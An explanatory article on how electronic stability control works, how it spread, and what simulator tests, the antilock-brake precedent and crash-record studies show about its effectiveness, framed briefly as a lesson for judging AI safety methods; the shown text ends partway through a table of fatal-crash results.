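# Electronic stability control: the evidence that it prevents crashes, its adoption, and what it suggests for judging AI safety methods

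## What electronic stability control does and how it reached the road

Electronic stability control (ESC) is a car safety system that compares the direction the driver is steering with how the car is moving, and brakes individual wheels to correct a skid. Carmakers sell it under names such as ESP, VSC and StabiliTrak, but the systems work in much the same way. They first sold it in 1995, and the United States, the European Union and many other countries later required it on new cars. This history is relevant to the general question of whether the spread of a safety technology shows that the risk fell.

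People now ask whether AI safety methods work, meaning training techniques, filters and monitors intended to reduce harmful behaviour by AI systems or harmful use of them. A developer may adopt such a method because it works, or because customers and regulators expect it, so adoption alone is weak evidence that it works. Electronic stability control (ESC) may be a clear example of a widely adopted safety method that works, because it spread to most new cars and police crash records cover similar cars with and without it.

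### How a driver loses control

In ordinary driving, a car turns in proportion to the movement of the steering wheel. According to *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Electronic Stability Control Systems*, the 2006 proposal by the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), to require ESC, this holds for ordinary vehicles on dry pavement up to a lateral acceleration of about half a g. Lateral acceleration is the sideways acceleration a driver feels in a bend, and one g is the acceleration of gravity. Nearly all of an average driver's experience is below that limit. Above it, the car responds later and by a different amount, so familiar steering movements are no longer correct.

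If the front tyres lose grip first, the car understeers, meaning it turns less than the driver intends and drifts towards the outside of the bend. If the rear tyres lose grip first, the car oversteers, meaning the tail slides outwards and the car turns too much, which can end in a spin. One car can do both within seconds, for example in a double lane change. A skilled driver can sometimes stop a spin by countersteering (briefly turning the wheel away from the intended direction), but NHTSA judged that average drivers in a panic were unlikely to do it.

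Even an expert driver cannot steer a car once it points too far away from its direction of travel. The angle between the two directions is called the sideslip angle. According to *Safety and Performance Enhancement*, by Liebemann, Meder and colleagues at the German parts maker Bosch, steering loses its power to turn the car at a sideslip angle of around 12 degrees on dry asphalt and about 2 degrees on polished ice. Two degrees is also roughly the most that drivers experience in everyday traffic, so a car on ice can stop responding to steering at an angle that would feel normal on a dry road.

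### From sensors to brakes

ESC builds on antilock brakes (ABS), the earlier system that keeps wheels from locking under hard braking. ABS already has wheel-speed sensors and a way to regulate brake pressure. ESC adds sensors for steering angle, lateral acceleration and yaw rate, which is how fast the car turns about its vertical axis. In NHTSA's example, a car that drives halfway round a circle in 10 seconds turns 180 degrees, so its yaw rate is 18 degrees per second.

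*VDC, The Vehicle Dynamics Control System of Bosch* (van Zanten, Erhardt and Pfaff, 1995), presented at a Detroit congress, describes the original Bosch design. The computer works out the motion the driver wants from the steering angle, the accelerator pedal and the brake pressure, and the car's actual motion from the yaw rate and the lateral acceleration. It then adjusts the brakes and the engine to reduce the difference. According to Bosch, its system compares the steering angle with the car's path 25 times a second.

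Engineers usually calculate the intended yaw rate from a simplified car with one front and one rear wheel. In a steady bend its yaw rate is

*r* = *vδ* / (*L* + *Kv*²)

where *v* is the speed, *δ* the angle of the front wheels, *L* the wheelbase (the distance between the axles) and *K* a constant for the car's tendency to understeer. With *K* at zero, the same steering angle would turn the car ever faster as its speed rose. Piancastelli, Frizziero and colleagues (2011), in *A Fuzzy Control Algorithm for the Electronic Stability Program*, note that such a car becomes unstable with increasing speed, and that a larger *K* makes it steadier but less willing to turn.

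The formula does not account for grip, so designers add a cap. In a steady bend, lateral acceleration equals the speed *v* times the yaw rate *r*. The tyres can supply at most *μg*, where *μ* is the friction coefficient, a measure of grip, and *g* is the acceleration of gravity. The yaw rate therefore cannot stay above *μg*/*v*, and the system's target is either the formula's value or this cap, whichever is lower. *Extended Pacejka Tire Model for Enhanced Vehicle Stability Control* (2023) uses this pair of equations, as does *A hierarchical lateral stability control strategy of distributed drive electric vehicles* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), for cars with a motor at each wheel. Some designs leave a margin. *Research on Yaw Stability Control Strategy for Distributed Drive Electric Trucks*, for example, sets the cap at 85% of *μg*/*v*.

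Suppose a car is travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) with its front wheels turned by 0.035 radians (2 degrees). If *L* is 2.7 metres and *K* is 0.0025, the intended yaw rate is 0.875 / (2.7 + 1.56), or about 0.21 radians per second (12 degrees per second). On dry asphalt, with *μ* around 0.9, the cap is about 0.35, so the car can follow the steering. On snow, with *μ* at 0.3, the cap is about 0.12. The driver has steered for a bend with a radius of about 120 metres, but the tightest bend the car can follow on snow at that speed has a radius of about 210 metres. ESC would aim for a yaw rate of 0.12 and treat a much higher measured rate as the start of a spin.

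NHTSA's account relies on a second way to get a reference. On a steady path, the yaw rate must equal the lateral acceleration divided by the speed. If the yaw sensor reads much more than that, the car is rotating faster than its path bends. The computer can detect this without knowing how slippery the road is.

The accuracy of the target depends on the model used to calculate it. *K* depends on the stiffness of the tyres, and the 2023 tyre study found that the stiffness of a high-performance summer tyre rose by 30% when 60% of the tread depth had worn away, and fell by 20–25% as the tyre went from cold to hot. *Extended Pacejka Tire Model for Enhanced Vehicle Stability Control* warns that ESC with fixed tyre values may brake too early, or set a wrong target in a dangerous bend and make the car less stable.

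When the gap between target and measurement passes a threshold, ESC chooses a wheel to brake. If the car oversteers in a left-hand bend, ESC brakes the right front wheel, on the outside of the bend. The drag on that side turns the car back to the right. Braking also uses up some of the tyre's grip, which weakens the sideways force pulling the nose into the bend. The rear brakes would add little, because in oversteer the rear tyres are already at their limit. For this reason, Pitschi, Sagmeister and colleagues (2026), in *Stability Control for Real World Testing in Autonomous Racing*, left them out of the ESC on their driverless race car. If the car understeers in the same bend, ESC brakes the left rear wheel, and the drag pulls the nose inwards. These corrections work even at sideslip angles where steering has almost no effect.

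Most systems also reduce engine power. In the design that Piancastelli and colleagues simulated, the system cuts engine torque by 30%, then 60%, then 95% as the yaw rate the driver demands rises further above the cap. Slowing down helps a great deal because the radius of the tightest bend a car can take is proportional to the square of its speed. In the snow example, slowing from 25 to 20 metres per second reduces that radius from about 210 metres to about 135.

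### What the mechanism predicts

ESC cannot create grip. NHTSA notes that a car entering a bend far too fast will still drift off the road, though without spinning. ESC also cannot help a driver who falls asleep or looks away and runs off a straight road, because the car is going where it is steered.

Stability control should therefore prevent some crashes that begin with a skid. Most of these are single-vehicle crashes, in which a vehicle leaves the road and hits something or rolls over. The effect should be greater on wet or icy roads. Stability control should also prevent some collisions between cars, since a skidding car can cross into oncoming traffic, but the effect there should be smaller.

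ESC should reduce rollovers more than other crashes. About 95% of rollovers in single-vehicle crashes happen because something trips the vehicle, such as a kerb, soft soil or a guard rail, according to an audit of US crashes from 1992 to 1996 that NHTSA cites. A vehicle that stays on the road seldom hits these things. Taller vehicles also tip more easily. The static stability factor, a standard measure of resistance to tipping, is the distance between the left and right wheels divided by twice the height of the centre of gravity. Liebemann and colleagues show that for a typical passenger car this factor far exceeds the grip its tyres can provide, so on a flat road the car slides before it tips. Sport utility vehicles and light trucks have less margin, and a skid that ends at a kerb is more likely to turn them over. ESC ought to prevent a larger share of their crashes, though we can't tell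 from the physics alone how much larger.

ESC should hardly affect other crashes. It does not help a car that is hit from behind while stopped at a red light, for example. Dang (2007), in *Statistical Analysis of the Effectiveness of Electronic Stability Control (ESC) Systems*, a study for NHTSA, put such cases in a control group, along with parked and reversing vehicles and those travelling below 10 miles per hour. If cars with ESC also had far fewer of the crashes that ESC cannot prevent, the likely explanation would be safer drivers or cars that were better in other respects.

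The causes of crashes also limit ESC's total benefit. In *POTENTIAL EFFECTIVENESS OF ELECTRONIC STABILITY PROGRAMS (ESP)*, Sferco, Page and colleagues (2001) reviewed 1,674 accidents in five European countries and judged that ESC would have had some influence in about 18% of injury accidents and 34% of fatal ones. This was a forecast based on accident causes, and "some influence" includes cases where ESC would only have made the accident less likely, so the real reduction should be lower. A later study that found ESC halved all fatal crashes in a similar fleet would therefore be suspect. Deaths should fall by a larger percentage than crashes overall because, in the US figures that NHTSA used, single-vehicle crashes accounted for almost half of serious and fatal injuries, even though only about one in seven light vehicles in police-reported crashes hit something other than another vehicle.

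### From the first cars to the mandates

Most of the dates below come from Bosch's *Staying on track*, a chronology by the company that supplied the first system.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1978 | Bosch launches ABS |
| 1983–84 | Bosch researchers propose better control when braking in bends; a development team starts work |
| 1992 | Bosch and Daimler-Benz set up a joint project, with 36 months to reach production |
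| 1995 | ESC goes on sale in the Mercedes-Benz S-Class |
| 1997 | First cars with ESC in the United States; a Mercedes-Benz A-Class tips over in a magazine's test |
| 1998 | ESC becomes standard on the A-Class |
| April 2007 | NHTSA publishes the final US rule, FMVSS 126 |
| September 2011 | The rule covers all new light vehicles in the United States |
| November 2011 | The EU requires ESC on new vehicle types |
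| November 2014 | The EU requires ESC on all newly registered cars |

Accounts differ on the month of the launch. Bosch dates the press debut to May 1995 and the first sales to September, while Autocar Pro's *Mercedes-Benz celebrates 20 years of life-saving ESP* lists the system as standard on the S 600 coupé from March. ESC began on very expensive cars, and it was an optional extra for most S-Class buyers.

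A public failure brought electronic stability control (ESC) to small cars. On 21 October 1997 the Swedish magazine *Teknikens Värld* put the new Mercedes-Benz A-Class, a compact car, through its "moose test", a sharp swerve like one a driver might make to avoid an animal. The car tipped over. Mercedes-Benz's *The test that changed everything* reports that the company made ESC standard on the A-Class from February 1998, retrofitted the 18,000 cars it had already delivered, and began extending the system to all its model series in 1999. The company also stiffened the A-Class's suspension and changed its tyres, so ESC was not the only difference between the later cars and the first ones.

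Mercedes-Benz did all this without data showing that the system reduced crashes. The earliest field study in Dang's review dates from 2003. The company had engineering reasons to expect a benefit, but it also had a reputation to repair, and this episode alone doesn't show which mattered more. Costs were also falling. In 1998 Bosch began making the yaw rate sensor as a micromechanical part, which was smaller, more reliable and cheaper. *Electronic stability control builds the foundation for SAFER ROADS* (Nesbitt, 2025) reports that more than 350 million vehicles had received Bosch's version of electronic stability control by October 2025.

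### The terms that crash studies use

A relative risk reduction is the percentage by which a risk falls. Suppose 10 in every 10,000 cars without ESC have a single-vehicle crash in a year, compared with 6 in every 10,000 cars with it. (These numbers, like the others below, are invented.) The relative reduction is 40%, and the absolute reduction is 4 crashes per 10,000 cars. Studies of ESC usually report the relative figure and call it effectiveness. This figure always applies to a particular class of crash. If one in seven crashes is a single-vehicle crash, preventing 40% of single-vehicle crashes reduces the number of all crashes by less than 6%.

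Researchers often don't know how far cars with and without ESC have travelled. They can instead use the number of control crashes, which ESC should not affect, as a stand-in for the amount of driving. This method is called induced exposure. Suppose cars without ESC had 200 single-vehicle crashes and 1,000 control crashes, a ratio of 0.20, and a smaller group of cars with ESC had 60 and 500, a ratio of 0.12. Dividing 0.12 by 0.20 gives an odds ratio of 0.6, and the effectiveness is one minus that, or 40%. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The method works only if ESC does not affect control crashes. If ESC caused more of them, the odds ratio would drop and ESC would look more effective than it is.

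A confidence interval shows how much chance could have moved the result. If researchers repeated a study many times and only chance varied, about 95 out of 100 of their 95% confidence intervals would contain the true value. For the counts just given, the interval for effectiveness runs from about 18% to 56%. With a tenth as many crashes in every group, the estimate would still be 40%, but the interval would run from a 77% reduction to a 59% increase. Because that interval includes no effect, researchers would call the result not statistically significant. More data narrows the interval but doesn't remove bias. If the drivers who bought cars with ESC were more careful than other drivers, a very large study could give a precise estimate that was still too high.

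## Simulator and track tests, and the warning from antilock brakes

An experiment can avoid the problem of careful buyers because the researchers decide who drives with ESC. In 2004, Yiannis Papelis and colleagues at the University of Iowa put ordinary drivers into simulated skids in the National Advanced Driving Simulator, where the driver sits in a real vehicle, sees a scene on all sides and feels the car's movements. Papelis said the simulator let the team observe people in conditions that would be too dangerous in real life, according to an announcement carried by The Auto Channel (2004).

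### The Iowa simulator study

NHTSA summarised the study in its 2006 proposal. The 120 drivers included equal numbers of men and women, and equal numbers aged 18–25, 30–40 and 55–65. Half drove a sport utility vehicle and half a midsize sedan. In each vehicle group, half the drivers had ESC on and half had it off. NHTSA does not say whether the researchers assigned drivers at random.

Each driver faced three emergencies. In one, a vehicle backed out of a driveway into the driver's lane on a road with a 65 mph limit. A second vehicle was approaching in the next lane, so the driver had to make a double lane change. In another, drivers took a bend that was easy at the speed limit and then met one that looked similar but tightened partway round. In the third, a gust of wind pushed the car towards oncoming traffic.

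Drivers lost control in 50 of 179 runs (28%) without ESC and in 6 of 179 (3%) with it, a relative reduction of 88%. Treating every run as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 73% to 95%. Most drivers contributed three runs each, so the runs were not fully independent, but chance is still an unlikely explanation for the difference. The benefit was about the same for men and women and for all three age groups.

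The trade magazine Government Fleet reported the result as "34 percent more drivers" keeping control, which sounds much less impressive. Both figures fit the same data, in which drivers kept control in 97% of runs with ESC and 72% without, since 97 is about 34% more than 72. The magazine's report came from Bosch, which belonged to an industry coalition that worked with the university on the study, so companies with an interest in selling ESC took part in the research.

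NHTSA called the result an 88% reduction in "loss-of-control crashes", but the researchers counted losses of control, which do not always end in a crash. The count also depends on how loss of control is defined. *Determining Loss of Control as a Means of Assessing ESC Effectiveness* (Papelis, 2006) presented an algorithm that detects it from the car's slip, yaw and yaw rate. This is more consistent than an observer's judgement, but ESC directly controls those same quantities. The algorithm might not count a car that drifted off the road while pointing the right way.

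The 28% also depends on the scenarios. The researchers wanted emergencies severe enough to make many drivers skid, and an ordinary driver may go years without facing one.

### The sine-with-dwell test

A regulator needs a test that gives the same result each time, so NHTSA replaced the human driver with a steering machine. In 2004 its engineers tried twelve manoeuvres on five vehicles, with ESC on and off. Wet surfaces gave variable results and caused sensors to malfunction, and the final test uses dry pavement. NHTSA chose a manoeuvre called sine with dwell because it made cars without ESC spin at smaller steering angles than the closest alternative did, and because a human driver could steer that way.

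The car coasts at 50 mph (80 km/h). The machine turns the steering wheel one way, then equally far the other way, following a sine wave at 0.7 cycles per second. It holds the wheel at the second extreme for half a second (the "dwell"), then returns it to straight ahead. This takes about two seconds. The machine repeats the movement in both directions at larger and larger angles, up to 270 degrees or 6.5 times the angle that produces a steady 0.3 g of lateral acceleration, whichever is greater.

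In one NHTSA example, a car with ESC off recovered from 80 and 120 degrees of steering but spun at 169 degrees. One second after the steering wheel had returned to centre, the car was still rotating at about 35 degrees per second. With ESC on, the same car recovered from 279 degrees in about 1.75 seconds.

To pass, a car must meet three criteria:

- One second after the steering ends, its yaw rate is no more than 35% of the peak.
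- After 1.75 seconds, its yaw rate is no more than 20% of the peak.
- It has moved at least 1.83 metres sideways (half the width of a 12-foot lane) 1.07 seconds after the steering begins.

The yaw limits come from a rule of thumb that a car has spun out if it ends up more than 90 degrees from its original heading. NHTSA predicted from a statistical analysis that a car meeting the limits would have at least a 95% chance of not spinning out. The sideways requirement is there because ESC could prevent a spin by locking the front wheels, but the car would then go straight into whatever the driver was trying to avoid. The proposal applied this requirement at steering angles of 180 degrees or more, while the text of the standard that NHTSA (2014) published applies it from five times the 0.3 g angle.

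NHTSA based these limits on the performance of cars already on sale. All 62 vehicles tested with ESC on met the yaw limits when the machine steered left first, and one failed when it steered right first. NHTSA set the required sideways distance as high as it could without ruling out some sport utility vehicles with an extra anti-rollover function. A car that passes therefore has ESC that stops a spin about as well as the systems of 2005 did, but the test doesn't measure how many crashes the system prevents. NHTSA took that figure from crash records, and linked the test to those records by estimating that more than 85% of the data in its crash study came from vehicles that would meet the new standard.

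The test also leaves out understeer and slippery roads. On many light trucks, ESC corrects understeer only when the road is slippery, because tightening the turn on dry pavement could tip the vehicle over. Testing this would need a slippery surface, and proving grounds can't reproduce the same amount of grip from one day to the next. A few cars without ESC pass the dry test, though NHTSA was certain they would spin on a slippery road. For these reasons the standard also requires certain equipment, including a computer that can brake each wheel separately.

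### Antilock brakes on the track and in taxis

ABS had done just as well in track tests more than a decade earlier. *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs* (Kahane and Dang, 2009), an evaluation for NHTSA, describes tests that the agency ran in Ohio between 1988 and 1991. (LTVs are light trucks and vans, a US class that includes sport utility vehicles, pickups and minivans.) Expert drivers made 494 straight-line panic stops in vehicles with four-wheel ABS, on surfaces from dry concrete to gravel, and the vehicles never swung off line. With ABS switched off, they swung off line in about half of the stops. ABS also let drivers steer round a curve or change lanes on wet surfaces while braking as hard as they could.

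With ABS, the typical stop was 5% shorter on dry concrete, 14% shorter on wet asphalt or concrete, and 43% shorter on a wet road sealant that is especially slippery under locked wheels. Stops on gravel were 28% longer, because ABS keeps the wheels from locking, and locked wheels dig in and pile up stones in front of them. A German study of past crashes among vehicles without ABS predicted that fitting it to every car could prevent 10–15% of severe crashes.

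An experiment with taxi drivers in Munich had already given reason for doubt. *Improved safety through improved technical measures* describes how Aschenbrenner and Biehl tested risk homeostasis theory, the idea that people accept a certain level of risk and use up any added safety by driving less carefully. They assigned drivers at random to taxis with or without ABS and collected accident data from 1981 to 1983. Because careful drivers could not choose the cars with ABS, the evidence is unusually strong for a study of a car safety device.

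The two groups crashed at the same overall rate but in different ways, according to Evans's 1998 General Motors paper, *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic*. Evans adds that the crashes ABS seemed to cause were less severe than those it seemed to prevent, so ABS probably still reduced harm. Aschenbrenner and Biehl studied driving behaviour in 1985 and 1986 and identified six ways drivers compensated for ABS, including paying less attention because they felt safer. The equal crash rates fit the theory's prediction, though they come from professional drivers in one city.

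### More cars off the road

ABS became standard on most General Motors cars in 1991 and 1992, which gave US researchers many similar cars with and without it to compare. NHTSA's first analysis, in 1994, used fatal crashes from 1989 to 1993. It compared the last two model years of each car without ABS to the first two with it, and used collisions between vehicles on dry roads as the control crashes.

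The older cars had 431 fatal crashes in which they rolled over or hit a fixed object, and 1,021 control crashes, a ratio of 0.422. The cars with ABS had 463 and 858, a ratio of 0.540. Dividing the second ratio by the first gives an odds ratio of 1.28, a 28% increase in fatal crashes off the road. The 95% confidence interval from these counts is about 9% to 50%. In 1996 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, also found a 28% increase.

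Other fatal crashes fell enough to cancel this out. Kahane and Dang later repeated the analysis with data from 1995 to 2007. The table shows both sets of estimates for passenger cars.

| Type of fatal crash | Early estimate, 1989–93 | Long-term estimate, 1995–2007 |
|---|---|---|
| All run-off-road crashes | +28% | +9% |
| Side impacts with fixed objects | +57% | +30% |
| Collisions with pedestrians, cyclists or animals | −27% (including trains) | −13% |
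| Collisions with other vehicles on slippery roads | −24% (wet roads only) | −12% (car with ABS at fault) |
| All fatal crashes | close to zero | −1% |

Evans found a similar pattern in crashes of every severity. He used police records from five states to compare the 1991 versions of seven General Motors models, which lacked ABS, with the 1992 versions, which had it. Rollovers rose by 39% relative to other crashes (standard error 16 percentage points), and crashes on wet roads fell by 10% relative to those on dry roads.

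Such a comparison can easily mislead, as Evans's figures for Texas show. At first, the models with ABS seemed to have 26% fewer wet-road crashes relative to dry-road ones. But other 1992 cars, whose brakes had not changed in this way, also had about 10% fewer than other 1991 cars. After correcting for this, Evans estimated the reduction at 18%.

He also found that on wet roads, cars with ABS were 32% less likely to run into the car in front and 30% more likely to be hit from behind. A car that stops sooner may get hit from behind more often, so cars struck in the rear are a poor control group for ABS. Kahane and Dang included them in their control group, so the true increase in run-off-road crashes could be somewhat larger than they estimated.

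These findings affected regulation but not sales. In 1991 Congress told NHTSA to consider new brake standards for light vehicles, including ABS, but in July 1996 the agency put off any ABS requirement indefinitely. Buyers still liked ABS, and from 1994 on, at least 55% of new cars in the United States had it each year, although the best available studies had found no net saving in lives.

### The search for an explanation

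Kahane and Dang list the main explanations that government and industry considered. Drivers might not have known how to use ABS, or might have driven more aggressively because they trusted it. They might also have steered too sharply in a panic, which does nothing when the front wheels are locked but can send a car with ABS off the road. Cars with ABS might have taken longer to stop on the loose ground beside the road. Early systems might have had faults, or the models that received ABS might have become sportier at the same time.

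NHTSA measured speeds at the roadside to see whether drivers with ABS drove more aggressively. It found no significant difference between cars with and without ABS, though the cars with ABS were slightly faster on average at every site. Drivers of newer cars also drove faster, so comparing new cars with ABS to older ones without it could be misleading. But drivers can take more risk without driving faster. *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes*, a study of taxi drivers, found that taxis with ABS followed the vehicle in front more closely. It found no link with speed, possibly because traffic was too dense for drivers to choose their own speed. Following too closely might cause rear-end collisions, but it does not obviously explain why a car would leave the road.

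In a separate experiment on the Iowa Driving Simulator, NHTSA tested panic steering, which seemed a more promising explanation. The experiment confirmed that drivers in an emergency brake and steer together, and sometimes steer too much. But few left the road as a result, and those with ABS had better control than those without.

The leading remaining explanation was that drivers didn't understand ABS. The pedal vibrates and the system makes a noise when ABS works, and some drivers may have responded by lifting their foot. Others pumped the pedal, as they had learned to do with ordinary brakes. From 1995 NHTSA, carmakers and insurers ran a campaign with the slogan "Stomp, stay, and steer", and the increase in run-off-road crashes then seemed to fade. In a follow-up for NHTSA in 2000, Hertz analysed crashes from 1995 and 1996 and found that the increases in fatal rollovers and side impacts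 were less than half as large as before, and no longer statistically significant for cars.

Farmer's 2001 study for IIHS was more informative because he followed the same model years over time. Those cars had a significant increase in fatal run-off-road crashes in 1993–95 but not in 1996–98. A fault in the original hardware would not normally go away on its own, so this suggested that the drivers were the cause.

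Harless and Hoffer (2002) found that the early increase came almost entirely from drivers who had been drinking. In 1993–95, drinking drivers in cars with ABS had 64% more fatal crashes than expected, while other drivers had 11% fewer. By 1996–98, the excess among drinking drivers had also disappeared. They suggested that these drivers had been slowest to learn how ABS works. This is possible, but the crash records did not include what drivers knew about their brakes.

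Broughton and Baughan (2000) sent questionnaires to 80,000 British car owners for *A survey of the effectiveness of ABS in reducing accidents* and received about 21,000 usable replies, which reported 1,684 accidents. Drivers with ABS reported about 10% fewer accidents, but adjusting for mileage, age and other differences cut the reduction to 3%, with a confidence interval that included zero. Men up to 55 had 16% fewer accidents with ABS, while women had 18% more and older men 10% more, though neither increase was statistically significant.

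Among drivers with ABS, those who knew more about it reported fewer accidents. But older men who understood ABS well still tended to report more accidents than similar men without it, so ignorance could explain only part of the pattern. The survey relied on people's own reports, and only a quarter of those who received it returned a usable reply.

### The long-term estimate

By 2009 Kahane and Dang had thirteen years of data, all from after the campaign began. They found a 9% increase in fatal run-off-road crashes for cars, with a 90% confidence interval of 3% to 15%. If ignorance had been the whole problem, the increase should have been close to zero. On wet, snowy or icy roads, where ABS is most likely to activate, the increase was 34%. On dry roads it was 4% and not statistically significant.

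They also explained why the earlier follow-ups had been too reassuring. Those studies covered only two or three years of crashes, so a real increase could easily fall short of statistical significance. Many models had also received front airbags at about the same time as ABS, and analyses that ignored this credited ABS with lives the airbags had saved.

The contrast between wet and dry roads counts against two of the other explanations. A sportier car should crash more on dry roads too, and the ground beside the road is loose in all weather. Side impacts with fixed objects rose more than other run-off-road crashes. Such side impacts usually follow a loss of directional control, which ABS prevented on the track. Kahane and Dang wrote that they still had no convincing explanation.

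ABS reduced crashes of all severities by 6% in cars and 8% in light trucks and vans, and non-fatal injury crashes by about as much. On slippery roads, cars with ABS caused 37% fewer collisions with other vehicles. The track tests correctly showed that ABS helps drivers stop and steer, but nobody could have predicted from them that it would have almost no effect on deaths.

### From a controlled test to a crash rate

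The Iowa study and the sine-with-dwell test are good evidence that ESC works once a skid begins. To estimate how many crashes it prevents, we also need to know what share of crashes begin with a skid that ESC could correct. Suppose ESC prevents 88% of losses of control, as it did in the simulator. If 30% of single-vehicle crashes begin with a loss of control, ESC would prevent about 26% of single-vehicle crashes, and if 60% do, it would prevent about 53%. These shares are invented, and a simulator can't show the real one, because the researchers choose how often emergencies happen in it.

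Drivers may also take more risks because they have ESC. If this raised all their single-vehicle crashes by 20%, the 26% reduction would shrink to 12%. A short simulator session gives drivers no time to develop such a habit. The ABS tests in Ohio were even further from everyday driving, since the drivers were experts who knew they were about to brake hard, and no test began with a car that was already sliding.

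ESC has an important advantage over ABS because it can act when the driver does nothing, whereas ABS cannot start until the driver brakes. A driver who has never heard of ESC can still benefit from it, so ignorance should be less of a problem. But a driver who knows about ESC and feels safer can still take a wet bend too fast.

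## Crash records compared by type of crash, before the mandates

A crash that ESC prevents leaves no record, so researchers can't count prevented crashes directly. Instead, they have to estimate how many crashes cars with ESC would have had without it, and compare that estimate with the number recorded.

The number of crashes a group of cars has depends partly on how far people drive them, which researchers rarely know. Page and Cuny, in *Is ESP Effective on French Roads?*, explain that comparing crash rates by distance in France would have meant assembling fleets with and without ESC and recording their mileage and crashes for several years, which is expensive because crashes are rare. Some studies divide crashes by the number of cars sold instead, but this treats a rarely driven car like one that covers 50,000 kilometres a year.

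### Induced exposure and its assumptions

Many of the early studies used induced exposure, which estimates the amount of driving from the number of control crashes. For example, a car that spends more time in traffic gets hit from behind more often, whether or not it has ESC.

Scully and Newstead (2007) state in *Preliminary Evaluation of Electronic Stability Control Effectiveness in Australasia* that the two groups of crashed vehicles must differ only in whether they have ESC. This main condition is stricter than necessary. Drivers with ESC can be more careful than other drivers, as long as their care reduces target and control crashes by the same proportion. The invented cases below show what happens when the assumptions fail. In each one, ESC prevents 40% of the target crashes that would otherwise have happened.

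| Case | Target crashes, relative to cars without ESC | Control crashes, relative to cars without ESC | Measured reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assumptions hold | 0.60 | 1.00 | 40% |
| ESC also prevents 10% of control crashes | 0.60 | 0.90 | 33% |
| Drivers with ESC are 20% safer in every type of crash | 0.48 | 0.80 | 40% |
| Drivers with ESC have 20% fewer target crashes for other reasons | 0.48 | 1.00 | 52% |
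| Drivers with ESC have 20% fewer control crashes because they avoid city traffic | 0.60 | 0.80 | 25% |
| Drivers with ESC take risks that raise every type of crash by 10% | 0.66 | 1.10 | 40% |

If ESC prevents some of the control crashes, researchers will underestimate its effect. Differences between drivers can bias the result either way. af Wahlberg and Dorn (2024) have since challenged the size of the effects these studies report, and driver selection is part of that dispute.

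The last and most worrying case is that drivers respond to ESC by driving less carefully everywhere. Target and control crashes would then rise together, and the odds ratio would not change. Page and Cuny thought this unlikely in the early years, because according to Bosch only 30% of drivers knew what ESC was. They also cited a Swedish check on rear-end collisions. Drivers who follow too closely or drive too fast should more often be the ones who hit the car in front, but cars with ESC were the striking car about as often as cars without it. Both points concern the short term, and Page and Cuny warned that drivers might adapt once they knew more about the system.

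### NHTSA's first estimate

In September 2004, Dang (2004) published preliminary results for NHTSA, using all multi-vehicle crashes as the control crashes. In five states, cars without ESC had 1,483 single-vehicle crashes and 19,444 multi-vehicle crashes, while cars with ESC had 699 and 14,090. This gives a 35% reduction in single-vehicle crashes, with a 95% confidence interval of 29% to 41%. For sport utility vehicles, the reduction was 67%. The reductions in fatal single-vehicle crashes were 30% for cars and 63% for sport utility vehicles.

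Multi-vehicle crashes are plentiful, but they are an imperfect control group because ESC should prevent some of them. Dang pointed out that this would make the true reduction in single-vehicle crashes larger than the estimate.

Differences in seat belt use could have made ESC look better at preventing fatal crashes than it was, because belts make some crashes survivable. In fatal single-vehicle crashes, 58% of the occupants of sport utility vehicles with ESC wore belts, compared with 49% in those without it. If a belt halves the risk of death, this difference would reduce fatal single-vehicle crashes by only about 6%, so it can't explain most of a 63% reduction. Among cars, belt use was about the same in both groups.

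### Choosing the cars and the control crashes

The full study followed in 2007. Police reports did not record whether a car had ESC, so Dang worked it out from the vehicle identification number, which identifies the make, model and model year. The number does not show whether a buyer ordered ESC as an option, so Dang used models that went from no ESC to standard ESC and left out the years in which it was optional. For the Chevrolet Corvette, for example, the 1997 model represented cars without ESC and the 2001–2004 models represented cars with it.

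This rule also reduces self-selection. Someone who pays extra for ESC may be unusually cautious, but everyone who bought a BMW 740i in 1998 got it. Buyers of the 1997 model, which didn't have ESC, were probably similar people.

The rule has the disadvantage of excluding most vehicles. NHTSA kept it for its update, *Crash Prevention Effectiveness of Light-Vehicle Electronic Stability Control* (2011), and later acknowledged that it had left a small sample even in that update.

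Too few fatal crashes involved stationary or slow-moving vehicles for these to form the control group alone, so Dang added vehicles hit from behind and vehicles whose drivers were not at fault in multi-vehicle crashes on dry roads. She left out drivers recorded as not at fault on wet roads, because police may misjudge fault and such a driver might have skidded.

Dang judged fault from factors that police had recorded, such as alcohol, distraction, speeding, failure to give way or a traffic charge. In a rear-end collision, the vehicle behind always counted as at fault. These rules are imperfect, but if some drivers in the control group had lost control, ESC would have prevented some control crashes and the estimate of its effect would be too low.

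### The results for fatal crashes

The fatal crashes came from the Fatality Analysis Reporting System (FARS), the US government's census of fatal road crashes, for 1997 to 2004. The main calculation for passenger cars needs four numbers:

| Passenger cars | Without ESC | With ESC |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal run-off-road crashes | 217 | 154 |
| Fatal control crashes | 166 | 183 |

The cars without ESC had 217 run-off-road crashes and 166 control crashes, or 1.31 run-off-road crashes for each control crash. At that rate, the cars with ESC, which had 183 control crashes, would have had about 239 run-off-road crashes. They had 154, which is 85 fewer. The odds ratio is (154/183) / (217/166), or 0.644, which is a 36% reduction.

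To estimate the uncertainty, Dang took the natural logarithm of the odds ratio, which is −0.440. Its standard error is the square root of the sum of one divided by each count:

√(1/217 + 1/154 + 1/166 + 1/183) = 0.150

Going 1.645 standard errors either side of the estimate and converting back gives 90% confidence bounds of 18% and 50%. The more usual 95% interval is 14% to 52%. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the small numbers of crashes.

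The next table gives the main results for cars and for light trucks and vans (LTVs). Nearly all of the LTVs were sport utility vehicles. The rollovers are single-vehicle crashes in which the first harmful event was the rollover itself or contact with the kerb or ditch that tripped the vehicle ("first-event rollovers"). A minus sign means an increase.

| Type of fatal crash | Cars without / with ESC | Reduction for cars (90% bounds) | LTVs without / with ESC | Reduction for LTVs (90% bounds) |
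|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control crashes | 166 / 183 | – | 153 / 95 | – |
| All run-off-road crashes | 217 / 154 | 36% (18 to 50) | 191 / 36 | 70% (56 to 79) |
| Rollovers | 36 / 12 | 70% (46 to 83) | 106 / 8 | 88% (77 to 94) |
| Multi-vehicle crashes, driver at fault | 176 / 157 | 19% (−4 to 37) | 108 / 44 | 34% (6 to 54) |
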